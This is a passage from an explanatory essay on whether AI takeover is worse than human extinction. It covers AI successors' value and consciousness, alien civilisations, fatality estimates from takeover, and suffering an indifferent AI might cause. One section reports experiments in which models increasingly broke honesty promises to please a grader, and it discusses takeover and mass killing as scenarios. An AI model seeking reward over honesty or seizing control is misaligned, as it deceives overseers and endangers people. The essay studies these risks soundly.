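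If every civilisation in the universe did this, each would give up its own planet and receive another, inside some other civilisation's computer. Christiano thought this exchange would be much better for everyone than a 10 percent risk of extinction. But selfish civilisations would keep their planets and gain new ones at the expense of generous ones. So the simulators should first test whether the simulated people would make the same offer if the positions were reversed, and release only those who would. If one civilisation in ten passed, the search would take ten times the resources.

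People deciding whether to release a simulated civilisation even have a selfish reason to do it. They can't be sure that they aren't simulated themselves, with someone outside watching how they choose, so being generous might get them released too.

The test may be impossible to carry out. Other researchers pointed out to Christiano that a complete simulation of a civilisation must include any simulations it runs, so the method could only pass control to smaller and smaller civilisations. An incomplete simulation would require predicting how aliens would behave, which might be about as hard as aligning an AI. Christiano thought that less demanding tests might be enough, such as simulating the individuals and groups who would make the key decisions. The example doesn't depend on the test being feasible, because it is meant to show only that some unaligned minds could be worth handing the universe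 to. It is persuasive to the extent that the simulated people resemble us in the ways that matter, and they have a history of evolution and social life that a trained network lacks.

Christiano guessed that unaligned AIs flourishing on their own terms would recover about 25 percent of the value lost by failing to align them, though he said more thought might move his estimate to 0 or above 90 percent. An average of 25 percent could mean that one AI in four is nearly as good as an aligned one and the rest are worthless, or that every unaligned AI achieves a quarter of the possible value, in which case none is a good successor by his definition. If the first is true, it would be very useful to learn which AIs are good, and he thought that building one might be a reasonable fallback if alignment proved too hard. He still preferred an aligned AI to a probably good successor, because humans could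 then take their time before deciding anything permanent.

His threshold is high because he compares the successor with an aligned AI. Forethought argues that if humanity deliberately hands over to AIs that pursue what is good, they need only do better than the future humanity would otherwise get, which might be poor. It also suggests a compromise in which today's values govern nearby space while distant regions are used to produce as much value as possible. A takeover wouldn't involve such an agreement, but the comparison with a mediocre human future still applies.

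### The utilitarian case for indifference

Matthew Barnett develops that comparison in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024). A total utilitarian wants the largest possible sum of welfare and counts the welfare of humans and machines equally. For a total utilitarian, then, aligning AI with human preferences helps only if it leads to more welfare. Barnett considers two reasons to think that it would.

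One argument is that aligned AIs are more likely to be conscious than unaligned ones. Barnett sees little reason to believe this, because developers will probably train both on much the same human writing and in similar ways. An AI with odd goals might still have experiences. It might feel satisfaction when it makes a paperclip, as a person may when buying a luxury watch. Barnett also expects AIs trained on human writing to pick up many human ideas about what is valuable, even if their preferences differ somewhat from ours.

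The other reason is that aligned AIs would share the human wish to create new conscious beings. Barnett replies that this wish is weaker than it looks. Few people are total utilitarians, birth rates are falling, and humans breed most of the animals they keep for food. Many people would also rather leave wild places alone than fill them with data centres running happy minds. Barnett expects aligned AIs to mainly produce what people want to consume, with any conscious machines being a by-product, just as they would be if AIs were producing things for themselves.

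In the earlier formula, the gain from preventing takeover is (1 − S) × (F − N), where F is the average value of futures in which humanity survives and N is the average value of takeovers. Barnett in effect argues that a total utilitarian has no strong reason to think F is larger than N. If they are equal, preventing takeover gains nothing in the long run, however likely takeover is. Barnett claims only that humans might not do better than unaligned AIs, not that unaligned AIs would create a wonderful universe. He also thinks alignment is clearly worthwhile for people alive today, who would prefer not to die.

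The weak point is the treatment of conscious minds as by-products. Suppose humans used 1 percent of their stars to create happy minds on purpose, and each of those stars supported ten thousand times as much happiness as a star used for ordinary production. That 1 percent would support about a hundred times as much happiness as all the other stars combined. These figures are invented, but people usually produce far more of something when they aim for it than when it arises by accident, so a small minority of altruists could create most of the value in a human future. Christiano argues similarly that if an AI wants an object that merely happens to be conscious, we should not expect the object to have much valuable experience, because nobody is trying to make that experience good.

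Barnett could answer that some AIs might be altruists too, because they learned from human writing. That is possible if many AIs with different goals share power after a takeover. If a single AI is in charge, the outcome depends on whether that AI is an altruist.

### Would anyone be there to enjoy it?

Estimates of whether such AIs would be conscious are very far apart. Soares is about 90 percent confident that if people built hundreds of superintelligences at random, fewer than 1 percent would be conscious. Even if all of them were conscious in the remaining 10 percent of cases, the chance for any one AI would be less than

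0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109

or about 11 percent. John David Pressman, who writes about language models and has built AI agents, puts the chance that AI successors would be conscious at about 80 percent.

Soares argues that powerful optimisation doesn't require experience. He imagines a machine that performs a random series of actions and, if the future that results isn't full of paperclips, resets time and tries another. The machine would steer the universe very effectively without thinking at all, which shows that steering doesn't in principle require consciousness. But real AIs can't reset time and have to do some thinking, so his argument also depends on the claim that human consciousness is an accident of our evolutionary history, which training an AI to be clever is unlikely to repeat.

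He is wary of inferring experience from behaviour. Suppose people matter morally because they silently say "I sneezed" after sneezing. We couldn't learn whether a dog does this by seeing it sneeze, since dogs sneeze for reasons that have nothing to do with the remark. Similarly, an AI might do many of the things that conscious people do without having whatever makes people conscious.

Barnett doubts that consciousness is so special. Many people believe octopuses are conscious, yet their last common ancestor with humans was a primitive worm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If both are conscious, evolution probably produced consciousness at least twice. Leading theories also explain consciousness by how a mind handles information rather than by anything unique to biology. On global workspace theory, for example, a mind is conscious of information that becomes available to many of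 its specialised processes at once. But the case for octopus consciousness rests largely on behaviour, the kind of evidence Soares distrusts. Octopuses also evolved under pressures much closer to ours than those that shape a neural network in training.

Pressman thinks the answer depends on how developers build the AI. A program that finds plans by searching through huge numbers of possible actions is unlikely to be conscious, so the more an AI relies on search, the less likely it is to be conscious. He thinks language models are more likely to be. They can correctly answer questions about their earlier intentions, and they claim to be conscious more often when researchers suppress the internal features associated with lying. He takes this as good evidence that they are aware of themselves, and weaker evidence that they feel anything.

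Part of the gap between 11 and 80 percent therefore comes from different assumptions about the AI. Soares means superintelligences drawn more or less at random, while Pressman means successors developed from models of human language. Evidence about today's language models is relevant to Soares's estimate only if the AI that takes over still resembles them.

A conscious AI ruler wouldn't guarantee a valuable universe. It might feel satisfaction in one data centre while filling a billion galaxies with lifeless cubes. An unconscious ruler might create conscious workers or simulations, whose lives could be good or terrible. Soares suspects that people would, on reflection, prefer an alien civilisation without feelings to an empty universe, if the civilisation had a rich history and made fascinating company. Someone who thinks that only experience matters would assign zero value to both.

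### Pressman's two buttons

Pressman is more hopeful about AI goals as well. He takes Yudkowsky's ingredients and asks how likely each would be in AI successors:

| Question about the successors | Guess |
|---|---|
| Would they be conscious? | 80% |
| Would there be several of them, able to care about one another? | 90% |
| Would they get bored with endless repetition? | 90% |
| Would they avoid feeding themselves empty rewards? | 80% |
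| Would they keep learning actively? | 90% |

He has practical reasons for several of these figures. Language models tend to fall into loops because repeating a word makes it more likely to come next, so any useful agent needs something like boredom to break out of them. Cheating to get rewards is also a problem that developers run into early and often, so they have a strong incentive to fix it before agents become powerful. On whether successors would care about each other, he thinks creatures that want to have fun would learn to have it together.

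Multiplying the five guesses gives about 47 percent. The guesses aren't really independent, and the product leaves out other ingredients, but it is a very different starting point from that of Yudkowsky and Soares. They would question whether a mechanism for avoiding loops amounts to boredom in the sense that matters. A puppet show in which no two lines are alike has no loops, and it could satisfy an AI that needed variety while still being worthless to everyone else.

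Pressman thinks an AI successor with a humanlike temperament, developed from a model trained on human culture, would be about 70 percent as valuable as the best use of the universe. He thinks deliberately causing human extinction for the sake of such a successor would be an atrocity, but he argues that the risk of extinction could be worth taking.

Button one stands for a 30-year pause in AI development, with a 15 percent chance of a nuclear war that kills 95 percent of people and destroys industry. Because the easily reached fossil fuels are gone, the survivors never rebuild industry, and humanity remains on Earth until it dies out. Button two stands for going ahead with AI, with a 10 percent chance that AIs kill everyone and then settle the universe, creating a future 70 percent as good as the one humans would have made.

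For the survivors of the war, Pressman assumes 580 million people at a time for a million years, or 5.8 × 10^14 years of life. The successors would have Bostrom's 10^34. If humanity's full future is worth 1, and humanity gets it whenever disaster doesn't strike, the expected values are

button one: 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (5.8 × 10^−20) ≈ 0.85

button two: 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.7 = 0.97

Pressman presses button two. He says he would switch to button one if the AI were a paperclip maximiser, but his numbers don't support this. Even with a worthless successor, button two is worth 0.90, which is more than button one, because its disaster is less likely. It also kills fewer people on average, 10 percent of those alive compared with 14.25 percent. On these figures, button one is the better choice only if the successor is worth less than −0.5.

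The quality of the successor matters more if the risk from AI is higher. Let r be the chance of takeover and v the value of what follows. Button two is better when

r × (1 − v) < 0.15

Pressing button two is the better choice if the risk of takeover is below 15 percent for a paperclip maximiser (v = 0), or below 50 percent for Pressman's successor (v = 0.7). So someone who puts the risk at 30 percent should press button two if they expect Pressman's kind of successor and button one if they expect Soares's.

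All this assumes the two risks are alternatives. In practice, a pause would only delay the decision about AI, and its supporters want to use that time to make takeover less likely. A pause that cut the risk from 40 to 5 percent would be very different from one that left it at 10 percent, and button one doesn't account for either figure. The calculation also treats value as linear.

### What training seems to instil

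Recent experiments test the third premise more directly. Developers now train language models heavily with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an automated grader scores the results. Training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Developers hope the model learns to do the task well, but it could instead learn to produce whatever the grader rewards. As long as both lead to the same behavior, nobody can tell which one the model has learned by watching it.

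To separate them, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model, each on its own set of thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. They then gave both copies coding tasks that the models could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

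The experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run that aimed only at capability and included no safety training. The early version broke its promise 40 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 24 percent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87 and 9 percent. Believing that the grader rewarded completion rather than honesty thus multiplied the odds of promise-breaking by about 2 early in training and by 68 later on.

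The same trend appeared in trivial matters, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership as training went on. The results changed comparatively little when the researchers set two other authorities against each other.

This is good evidence that training can instil a motive nobody asked for. It also bears on Barnett's hope that AIs will pick up human ideas of value from human writing, because having a human concept of honesty was not enough to make the late model honest. The model understood that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and its written reasoning sometimes acknowledged the conflict, but it broke its promise anyway.

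Reward-seeking may also become more common as training grows more varied, because working out what the grader wants helps in every task, while other habits help only in some. In the simple mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it starts out very rare, provided that training is diverse enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, turns this kind of reasoning into a general framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common. The framework, which the researchers tested on real training runs, predicts that more varied training with the same amount of computing favours strategies that work across many tasks.

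But developers can also train for good traits. Researchers at OpenAI rewarded models for truthfulness, fairness and similar traits in realistic conversations, then tested them on more than 50 other benchmarks. The improvement carried over to situations outside the training and persisted under adversarial pressure. So the o3 results don't show that every model would come to care mainly about its grader, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of tasks they tested.

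We can infer little from these experiments about what an AI would do with a universe. A model that values the grader's approval for its own sake might seize the grading process, set its score to the maximum and use every star to protect it, which would be about as valuable as making paperclips. A model that pleases the grader only to avoid being changed must have some further goal, which could be anything from making titanium cubes to building a flourishing civilisation. Højmark and colleagues' method can't distinguish the two models because they behave the same way while a grader is present, but after a takeover there would be no grader unless the AI kept one.

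The motives that researchers measure now might not last until a takeover. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that training could favour about equally. Redwood's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that such motives could be unstable once AIs are deployed. A single copy might be enough to change the others' motives if it adopted an ambitious long-term goal, perhaps by chance or because someone gave it an unusually ambitious task, and spread the goal through shared memory.

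## Is takeover worse than extinction from another cause?

So far we have valued extinction at zero, on the assumption that nothing worthwhile replaces humanity. That assumption may be wrong for a pandemic that killed every human, because it would leave the rest of life on Earth alive. Other animals would go on evolving, and their descendants might eventually build a civilisation. If none did, aliens might some day reach this part of space and find it free. An AI that killed every human and then expanded would prevent both outcomes, because it would be using the same planets and stars and would have good reason to defend them.

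The forum post *Alien colonization of Earth's impact on the relative importance of reducing different existential risks* gives a simplified example in which there is one advanced civilisation for every 100 galaxies, and each can reach its own 100 and those of its neighbours. If an AI from Earth turns our 100 galaxies into paperclips, the neighbours cannot use them, whereas if a pandemic ends humanity, the neighbours can settle them.

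Let V be the value of the future if humanity keeps control of it. Let q be the share of humanity's resources that others would use, on average, if humanity were gone, and let r be the value of their use as a fraction of the value of ours. Then

loss from extinction = V × (1 − q × r)

loss from takeover = V − N

where N is, as before, the average value of the futures that follow a takeover. The second line assumes that the AI keeps everyone else out.

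Suppose our future would be worth 1 and that, if we went extinct, others would use 64 percent of the resources, half as well as we would. Extinction then loses 1 − 0.64 × 0.5, or 0.68. A takeover that produces only paperclips loses 1, about one and a half times as much. Takeover would be the smaller loss only if the AI created a future worth more than 0.32. Christiano guesses that unaligned AIs would recover about 25 percent of the value, which is slightly less than that.

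### Who else might use the stars?

Humanity's nearest potential successors would evolve from species already on Earth. Riché (2025), in *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources*, points out that the Earth should stay habitable for another one to two billion years, which may be enough for a second intelligent species to appear. By Ord's estimate, the reachable universe shrinks by one part in five billion a year, so a species that took 100 million years to appear could reach only about 2 percent less of it than we could. But if human-level intelligence normally takes far longer than a billion years to evolve, humans were lucky, and it probably won't evolve on Earth again.

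Soares thinks there are probably aliens too, because humans appeared so early in the universe's history. If life almost never arises, a lone species like ours could appear at any time while the universe has the right chemistry. If life arises readily, ambitious civilisations will soon claim most of the available space, and any new species has to appear before they do. Humans seem to have appeared within roughly a billion years of when life first became feasible. Soares counts this early arrival as at least weak to moderate evidence that life is common, since it is what we should expect in that case.

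The same reasoning suggests how far away the aliens are. Without the dinosaurs, intelligent life might have evolved on Earth about 100 million years earlier, so humans are at least that late. If many civilisations had started that early within 100 million light-years, some would have expanded at close to the speed of light and would already be here. Soares therefore expects the nearest aliens to be more than 100 million light-years away. Humanity, or its AI, would still have a sphere of stars perhaps 250 million light-years in radius.

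### Grabby aliens

Soares credits much of this thinking to the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) model it quantitatively in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. Their model starts from "hard steps", evolutionary changes that take so long on average that most planets never complete them. If advanced life requires n hard steps, the chance that a planet completes them all within a time T is proportional to T^n. They use 6 as a middle estimate for n, so a planet habitable for ten times as long as the Earth would be a million times as likely to produce a civilisation.

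This makes humanity seem surprisingly early. The smallest stars can burn for trillions of years, and if their planets are habitable, nearly all civilisations should appear around them in the distant future. The researchers estimate that more than 99 percent of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

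Their explanation is a deadline. "Grabby" civilisations expand at a common speed, visibly change the regions they control, and prevent others like us from arising there. Once they have filled the universe, it is too late for anyone new to appear in empty space. The model needs three numbers:

- **The number of hard steps**, which the researchers estimate from the timing of events in the Earth's history.
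- **How often grabby civilisations begin**, which they estimate by treating our own date as a typical starting date.
- **How fast they expand**, which must be a large fraction of the speed of light, because we would probably see slower ones covering large parts of the sky.

From these, Hanson and colleagues calculate that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe and that we could meet them in 200 million to 2 billion years. Each would end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, so humanity would get at most 0.15 percent of the roughly 20 billion galaxies in reach. This makes the future smaller than it first appeared, but it reduces the losses from a pandemic and from a takeover by the same factor. Neighbours would sooner or later take most of what humanity left behind, and that is what matters for comparing the two.

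### Are the neighbours really there?

The model depends on what we should infer from our own existence. In the two main approaches, you reason as if you were a random pick from a group of observers. The group is all observers who actually exist under the self-sampling assumption, and all who might have existed under the self-indication assumption, which therefore favours theories that predict more people like you.

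The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* tries both self-indication and self-sampling. With self-indication, we will almost certainly have many grabby neighbours. With self-sampling, which Hanson and colleagues use implicitly, the replication gives the opposite of their result, with a probability of about 85 percent that no grabby civilisations exist in the region we could ever affect. This is because our seemingly early date can be explained without a deadline. Advanced life may be unable to arise around small, long-lived stars, in which case humans aren't early. If we knew that planets around those stars were habitable, self-sampling would favour grabby aliens again. So the answer depends partly on whether a planet close to a dim red star can support complex life, which astronomers may be able to find out.

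Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, also give reason to doubt that we have alien neighbours. Estimates of the number of alien civilisations usually multiply several factors, such as how often life starts on a suitable planet. When the researchers replace the single best guess for each factor with the full range of scientific uncertainty, they find a large probability of little or no alien life, even using optimistic estimates from the literature.

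A different criticism is that aliens may be hard to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that the absence of visible aliens counts against loud civilisations but doesn't rule out machines that expand quietly. If such machines exist, we can't infer that grabby civilisations must travel fast from the fact that we don't see them, and the estimate of when we would meet them loses much of its support.

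The 64 percent in the example comes from Lukas Finnveden, who simulated civilisations spreading at 80 percent of the speed of light. On average, probes from Earth reached 5 percent of the reachable universe before anyone else. Without humanity, other civilisations would eventually have occupied 64 percent of that space. Riché treats this as a conservative figure and prefers 84 percent, based on the Center on Long-Term Risk's simulations.

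But neither figure is simply the chance that neighbours exist. Riché finds that the claim mostly fails on causal decision theory, which counts only what a choice brings about. It holds for people who think that in a vast universe they are also, in effect, choosing for exact copies of themselves on other planets. There are more copies if civilisations are common, so someone deciding for all of them should give that possibility extra weight. Someone who finds this strange can reasonably use a much lower q. If there is a 15 percent chance of having neighbours, and they would take 64 percent of the space, q is only about 0.1.

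The table shows how much this matters when the takeover itself is worth nothing.

| Share others would use (q) | Value of their use (r) | Loss from extinction | Loss from takeover, relative to extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 1 | the same |
| 0.10 | 1 | 0.90 | 1.1 times |
| 0.64 | 0.5 | 0.68 | 1.5 times |
| 0.64 | 1 | 0.36 | 2.8 times |
| 0.84 | 1 | 0.16 | 6.3 times |
| 0.64 | −1 | 1.64 | 0.6 times |

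### Would they do anything good with it?

In the last row, aliens would do as much harm as humans would do good, so extinction that leaves space to them is worse than a takeover that produces paperclips. Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) argue in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that whoever colonised space after us, whether aliens, the descendants of other animals or an uncontrolled AI, might on average do worse with it than humanity would. If so, even someone who expects a human future to be bad might want humanity to survive, to prevent something worse from colonising space.

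Soares is more hopeful. His best guess is that a universe run by a random alien species would be a good deal better than an empty one, and that conscious, sadistic aliens are fairly rare. He expects aliens' values to overlap with ours more than an AI's would, because evolution shaped both aliens and humans. But a mind that cares about the same things we do is better able to produce what we would hate as well as what we would love.

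Soares fears that humans will accidentally destroy themselves with misaligned AI, and some aliens would make the same mistake. He makes what he calls a wild guess that a third of technologically advanced species do so. If those AIs expand and produce nothing of value, a third of humanity's possible replacements are worthless. In the first example, r then falls from 0.5 to 0.33, and takeover is only about 1.3 times as bad as extinction.

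He also suspects that value drops by a large factor between unaided humans and a random alien species, and by another large factor between the aliens and a misaligned AI. If aliens would achieve a hundredth of what humanity would, and q is 0.64, extinction loses more than 99 percent of V, and takeover is only negligibly worse. In an online debate, one longtermist (someone who gives great moral weight to the far future) put aliens at 50 to 90 percent of the value of human control and AIs that take over at 10 to 30 percent. With the middle of each range and the same q, extinction loses 55 percent of V and takeover loses 80 percent.

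An AI catastrophe also might not stop aliens from settling space. A commenter on the forum post about alien colonisation agrees that a single superintelligence spreading through space would be a serious obstacle to aliens, but doubts that every AI disaster would end that way. Killing everyone is easier than killing everyone and then keeping the power stations and chip factories running. An AI that could only do the first would leave space as open to aliens as a pandemic that killed everyone. On this view, if an AI is going to wipe out humanity and do nothing worthwhile afterwards, it is better that it never leaves Earth.

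### Would an AI spare people?

The pandemic in this comparison kills everyone, but a takeover might not. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs seize effectively all power, about half of the people alive will die on average, with about a 25 percent chance of human extinction. He counts drastically changing people's minds against their will as killing them.

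Most of the danger, in his view, comes from industry. AIs that build factories and power plants as fast as they can might boil the oceans or take the Earth apart, and people would die as a side effect. He gives this a 15 percent chance of causing extinction. He adds about 5 percent for the takeover itself, because killing people might help an AI to win or to stay in power, and 4 percent for AIs that want to kill people or remake them. Even when humanity survives, he expects about 35 percent of people to die, which gives

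0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

The main argument that an AI would spare humanity is that it would lose very little by doing so. Greenblatt thinks keeping humans alive would probably delay an AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. By Ord's figure, a one-year delay would lose the AI one five-billionth of the resources it could reach. An AI that cared about people even slightly should be willing to give that up.

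The AI might care about human survival because training left it with some concern for humans, as Christiano suggests. Aliens that it met later might also reward it for having spared us, and some AIs might make bargains with distant minds that they could predict but never contact. Greenblatt puts the chance of at least a slight motive at about 85 percent, but allows a 20 percent chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough. The AI might be too impatient to wait a month, or several AIs might be racing each other and unable to agree to slow down. It might also neglect to save us, as people and organisations often neglect their least important goals. That leaves roughly a 70 percent chance that a slight motive exists and is enough to save people from industrial expansion.

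Survival might not be pleasant. An AI with only a slight motive to keep people alive could still boil the oceans and house them in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software. Greenblatt thinks this might take as little as a trillionth of its resources. A slight motive also wouldn't do much to protect people during the takeover, when killing them could give the AI a real advantage.

A reader who replied to Greenblatt shares many of his intuitions but puts the chance of even slight concern for humans at no more than 10 to 15 percent. The reader argues that a superintelligence would keep an undistorted concern for humans only if developers came so close to solving alignment that there would probably be no takeover. A half-learned concern would more likely lead to crude simulated humans praising the AI all day. Concern from aliens would help only if they cared about humans in particular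 and would not accept a trillion other happy beings instead. If the reader's 15 percent replaces Greenblatt's 85, the chance that a slight motive saves people from industrial expansion falls from about 70 percent to 12.

The argument therefore depends mostly on whether an AI would still have some real concern for people if training failed to make it obedient. Greenblatt's side is easier to believe because sparing people would take few resources, so even slight concern would be enough. But his numbers are guesses, and he describes the notes as low-effort.

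### Does it matter whether anyone survives?

Greenblatt doesn't think the answer should change what most people do about AI. Whether 25 or 90 percent of people died, humans would lose control, and the rest of the universe would probably be much less valuable. On a linear view of value, a small human reserve adds almost nothing to the total, so many longtermists treat takeover as almost equally bad with or without survivors.

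For people alive today, the difference between 25 and 90 percent is about five billion lives. If we consider only what happens to them, the comparison with the pandemic is reversed, and takeover is the lesser disaster unless it leaves the survivors in a state worse than death. The pandemic kills all eight billion, while on Greenblatt's estimate a takeover would kill about four billion.

This disagreement stems from different views about why extinction is bad. The philosopher Émile Torres, writing in 2025 about extinction by superintelligence, distinguishes the process of going extinct from the condition of being extinct, and sorts these views by how they judge each.

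On **equivalence views**, extinction is bad only because of how it happens. Billions of violent deaths would be worse than anything in history, and knowing that no one would come afterwards might make the last months worse, but the absence of people would not itself be bad. On these views, it would not be bad if an AI used honest arguments to persuade everyone not to have children and humanity died out peacefully over 120 years. How bad a pandemic or a takeover is depends only on the deaths and suffering it causes, not on who ends up controlling the galaxies. Torres leans towards this view.

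On **further-loss views**, the absence of humanity is also bad, even if everyone chooses it. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Parfit's judgement about the last one percent is also a further-loss view. But people who hold these views regret different losses. Someone who regrets the missing happiness can accept happy aliens as a replacement, and the formula fits that view well. Others regret the end of human music, friendship and jokes, or of projects that generations have worked on, such as a complete scientific theory of the universe. For them, aliens are no replacement, so r is close to zero and the pandemic is about as bad as an AI that kills everyone. They also have a strong reason to care about survivors, because even a small community could continue some of these things.

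Bostrom defines humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life, which could include the AI. By that definition, humanity would survive even if an AI killed every member of our species and took our place. Two people who both say they want to prevent human extinction can therefore disagree about whether this outcome counts as extinction.

On **pro-extinctionist views**, a world without humans would be better than one with them. Some supporters think life contains more suffering than happiness, and others point to the damage that humans do to the rest of nature. Almost all of them oppose killing anyone, and would accept extinction only if people chose to stop having children. They would still see some improvement in a world where everyone had died, but they could disagree about which disaster left the better world. An environmentalist would prefer a pandemic, which spares other species, to an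 AI that turns everything into paperclips. The nineteenth-century German philosopher Eduard von Hartmann hoped that civilisation would advance until it could end all life in the universe, and a pessimist who shared that hope might prefer the AI. A pandemic would leave other animals and aliens free to start again, while an unconscious AI that held every star it could reach would stop new life from arising there.

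## Could an AI that does not care about suffering cause a great deal of it?

*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) argues that an AI might create more suffering than has ever existed on Earth without wanting to hurt anyone. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* calls these risks "incidental" because the suffering is a side effect of some other goal. A pessimist who prefers an unconscious AI to a pandemic, because the AI would stop new life from arising, assumes that the AI wouldn't create suffering of its own. Suffering that an AI inflicts on purpose has different causes.

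The argument begins with pain, which makes an animal pull away from whatever is damaging it and avoid the same danger next time. Because pain evolved, Sotala and Gloor think it may be the simplest way to produce this behaviour. A superintelligence in charge of many stars would need robots to mine and build, and programs to plan and calculate. It would give them the ability to feel pain if that were the most efficient way to make them do their jobs. Humans have some sympathy for those who work for them, because empathy helped our ancestors to cooperate. An AI without rivals would have no such reason to feel for anyone, so its workers' suffering would not deter it from making them, perhaps in enormous numbers.

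Pleasure might make up for some of this, but Sotala and Gloor doubt that the workers would feel much of it. They draw on the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's theory that negative emotions prompt a specific response, as when fear makes us want to escape. Positive emotions such as joy instead encourage play, through which people build skills and friendships for later. An AI that wanted obedient specialists would have more use for the negative emotions.

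This part of the argument is weak, because a worker could also learn by comparing larger rewards with smaller ones. The philosopher David Pearce has proposed minds that run on "gradients of bliss", which would notice when things got worse without suffering. An indifferent AI would have no reason to favor either this design or a painful one.

### Workers, subroutines, simulations and experiments

Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, described most of the possible sources several years earlier in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011). He asks whether a paperclip maximiser might reduce suffering by wiping out any wild animals on other planets. He thinks it might, but points out that a generally intelligent machine would do more than make paperclips. It would need robots to run its factories and mines, and scientists and engineers to design them. The Foundational Research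 Institute suggests that pain could guide such workers, much as it teaches people not to touch a hot plate.

The victims could also be much smaller than a worker. A subroutine is a part of a program that does one job, such as sorting a list. A suffering subroutine is a component that suffers but is too simple to tell anyone, so the larger system may be content. Reducing Suffering's *What Are Suffering Subroutines*, also by Tomasik, illustrates this with a thought experiment in which the citizens of China simulate a brain by telephoning one another. The citizens might be tired and miserable while the brain they simulate is happy and relaxed.

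A third source is what Bostrom calls mind crime, which is harm to conscious beings inside an AI's own computations. An AI studying human psychology might simulate people in enough detail to make them conscious, test them in various situations and then delete them. An AI might also simulate the evolution of life on many planets to estimate its chance of meeting aliens, and so repeat the suffering of wild animals each time. Tomasik adds that an AI preparing for war might simulate huge numbers of battles, including the fighters.

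Tomasik also expects a paperclip maximiser to perform laboratory experiments on sentient creatures. These could be terrible for the victims, who might include surviving humans. But living creatures need space and food and develop slowly, so experiments on them would probably add little to the total suffering if the AI also ran billions of simulations.

Research may also end, because an AI that had worked out human psychology could send the results to every star it controlled without running the simulations again. Its industry would need workers and subroutines for as long as it operated, so their suffering could add up to far more than that in the simulations.

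### Does good work require pain?

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the workers would feel anything. In *Effectiveness, Consciousness, and AI Welfare*, another supplement to their book, they point out that different structures often do the same job. Birds grind their food with swallowed stones in a gizzard instead of chewing it with teeth as mammals do, and a robot arm works without the blood a human arm needs. Pain may likewise be only one of many ways to avoid damage, and evolution could produce only those reachable in small steps.

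They also discuss AIXI, an equation that describes an ideal reasoner with infinite computing power. Like Soares's machine that resets time, it could in theory achieve a great deal without feeling anything. But they add in a note that AIXI's hypotheses about the world would be so large that conscious observers could live inside them. So although AIXI suggests that an AI might not need sentient workers, it is also an extreme case of mind crime.

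*Losing the Future* describes pleasure and pain as signals to repeat or not repeat an action. They are attached to an old learning system, on which evolution later built deliberation. The paper's guess is that the most efficient decision-maker, like Deep Blue, would work without pleasure or pain.

Workers that an AI designs from scratch probably wouldn't need to feel pain. An animal has to learn from its own injuries, but an AI could copy everything it knew about a danger into every worker before any of them encountered it. A warning signal doesn't have to hurt, either. People pull a hand off a hot stove by reflex, slightly before they feel the pain.

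But the first workers might not be designed from scratch. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that training AIs to predict humans will probably make them copy some aspects of human consciousness. An AI's models of particular people might be detailed enough to be briefly conscious, or the machinery for modelling feelings might prove useful elsewhere and give the AI feelings of its own. They expect a superintelligence to replace such machinery with something more efficient, so the risk depends on how long that would take.

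### Why inefficient minds might stay in use

Farming shows how suffering can persist without being useful. People slaughtered about 68 billion animals for food in 2012. A chicken's suffering doesn't improve the meat, but farmers raise chickens because evolution has already produced an animal that grows meat, and growing it from cells costs more. Sotala and Gloor also report a more hopeful view that people are lazy rather than evil and will stop farming animals once a cheaper method exists, just as machines reduced the demand for slaves.

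An AI that took over would also inherit working designs for digital labour. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) considers digital copies of human brains and the near-term successors of today's AI systems. Both would take far more computing power to develop than to run, so their owners could profit by copying them in huge numbers as cheap labour. If these systems could suffer, the AI might begin its expansion with billions of suffering workers.

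The desire to expand quickly would give the AI little reason to keep its old workers for long. A year's delay would put only about one part in five billion of the reachable universe beyond its reach, so a year spent on a better design would be worthwhile if it made the workers more efficient by more than that fraction. The AI could also set off with the old workers and replace them later.

Sotala and Gloor's example of an AI that causes suffering through haste is one that does care about suffering. It aims to maximise happiness minus suffering, and it estimates that every second of delay loses 10^14 potential lives. It might therefore send out robots that suffer rather than take the time to invent ones that suffer less. But it would have a strong reason to replace those robots as soon as it could.

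Competition could prolong suffering. Bostrom imagines an economy of digital minds that work constantly, and warns that anxious or unhappy minds might be the most productive. Robin Hanson expects such workers to be generally happy, but Sotala and Gloor reply that this depends on economic pressure happening to favor well-being. However, if workers without feelings did the same job with less energy, AIs that kept sentient ones would fall behind. So competition preserves suffering only if the suffering is useful or if changing the workers' design is dangerous, which it might be if an AI couldn't be sure that the new workers would share its goals.

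By-product suffering therefore seems most likely early in an AI's expansion. It could last billions of years only if pain were close to the best solution, or if the AI were unable or unwilling to change its workers.

### Which systems can suffer?

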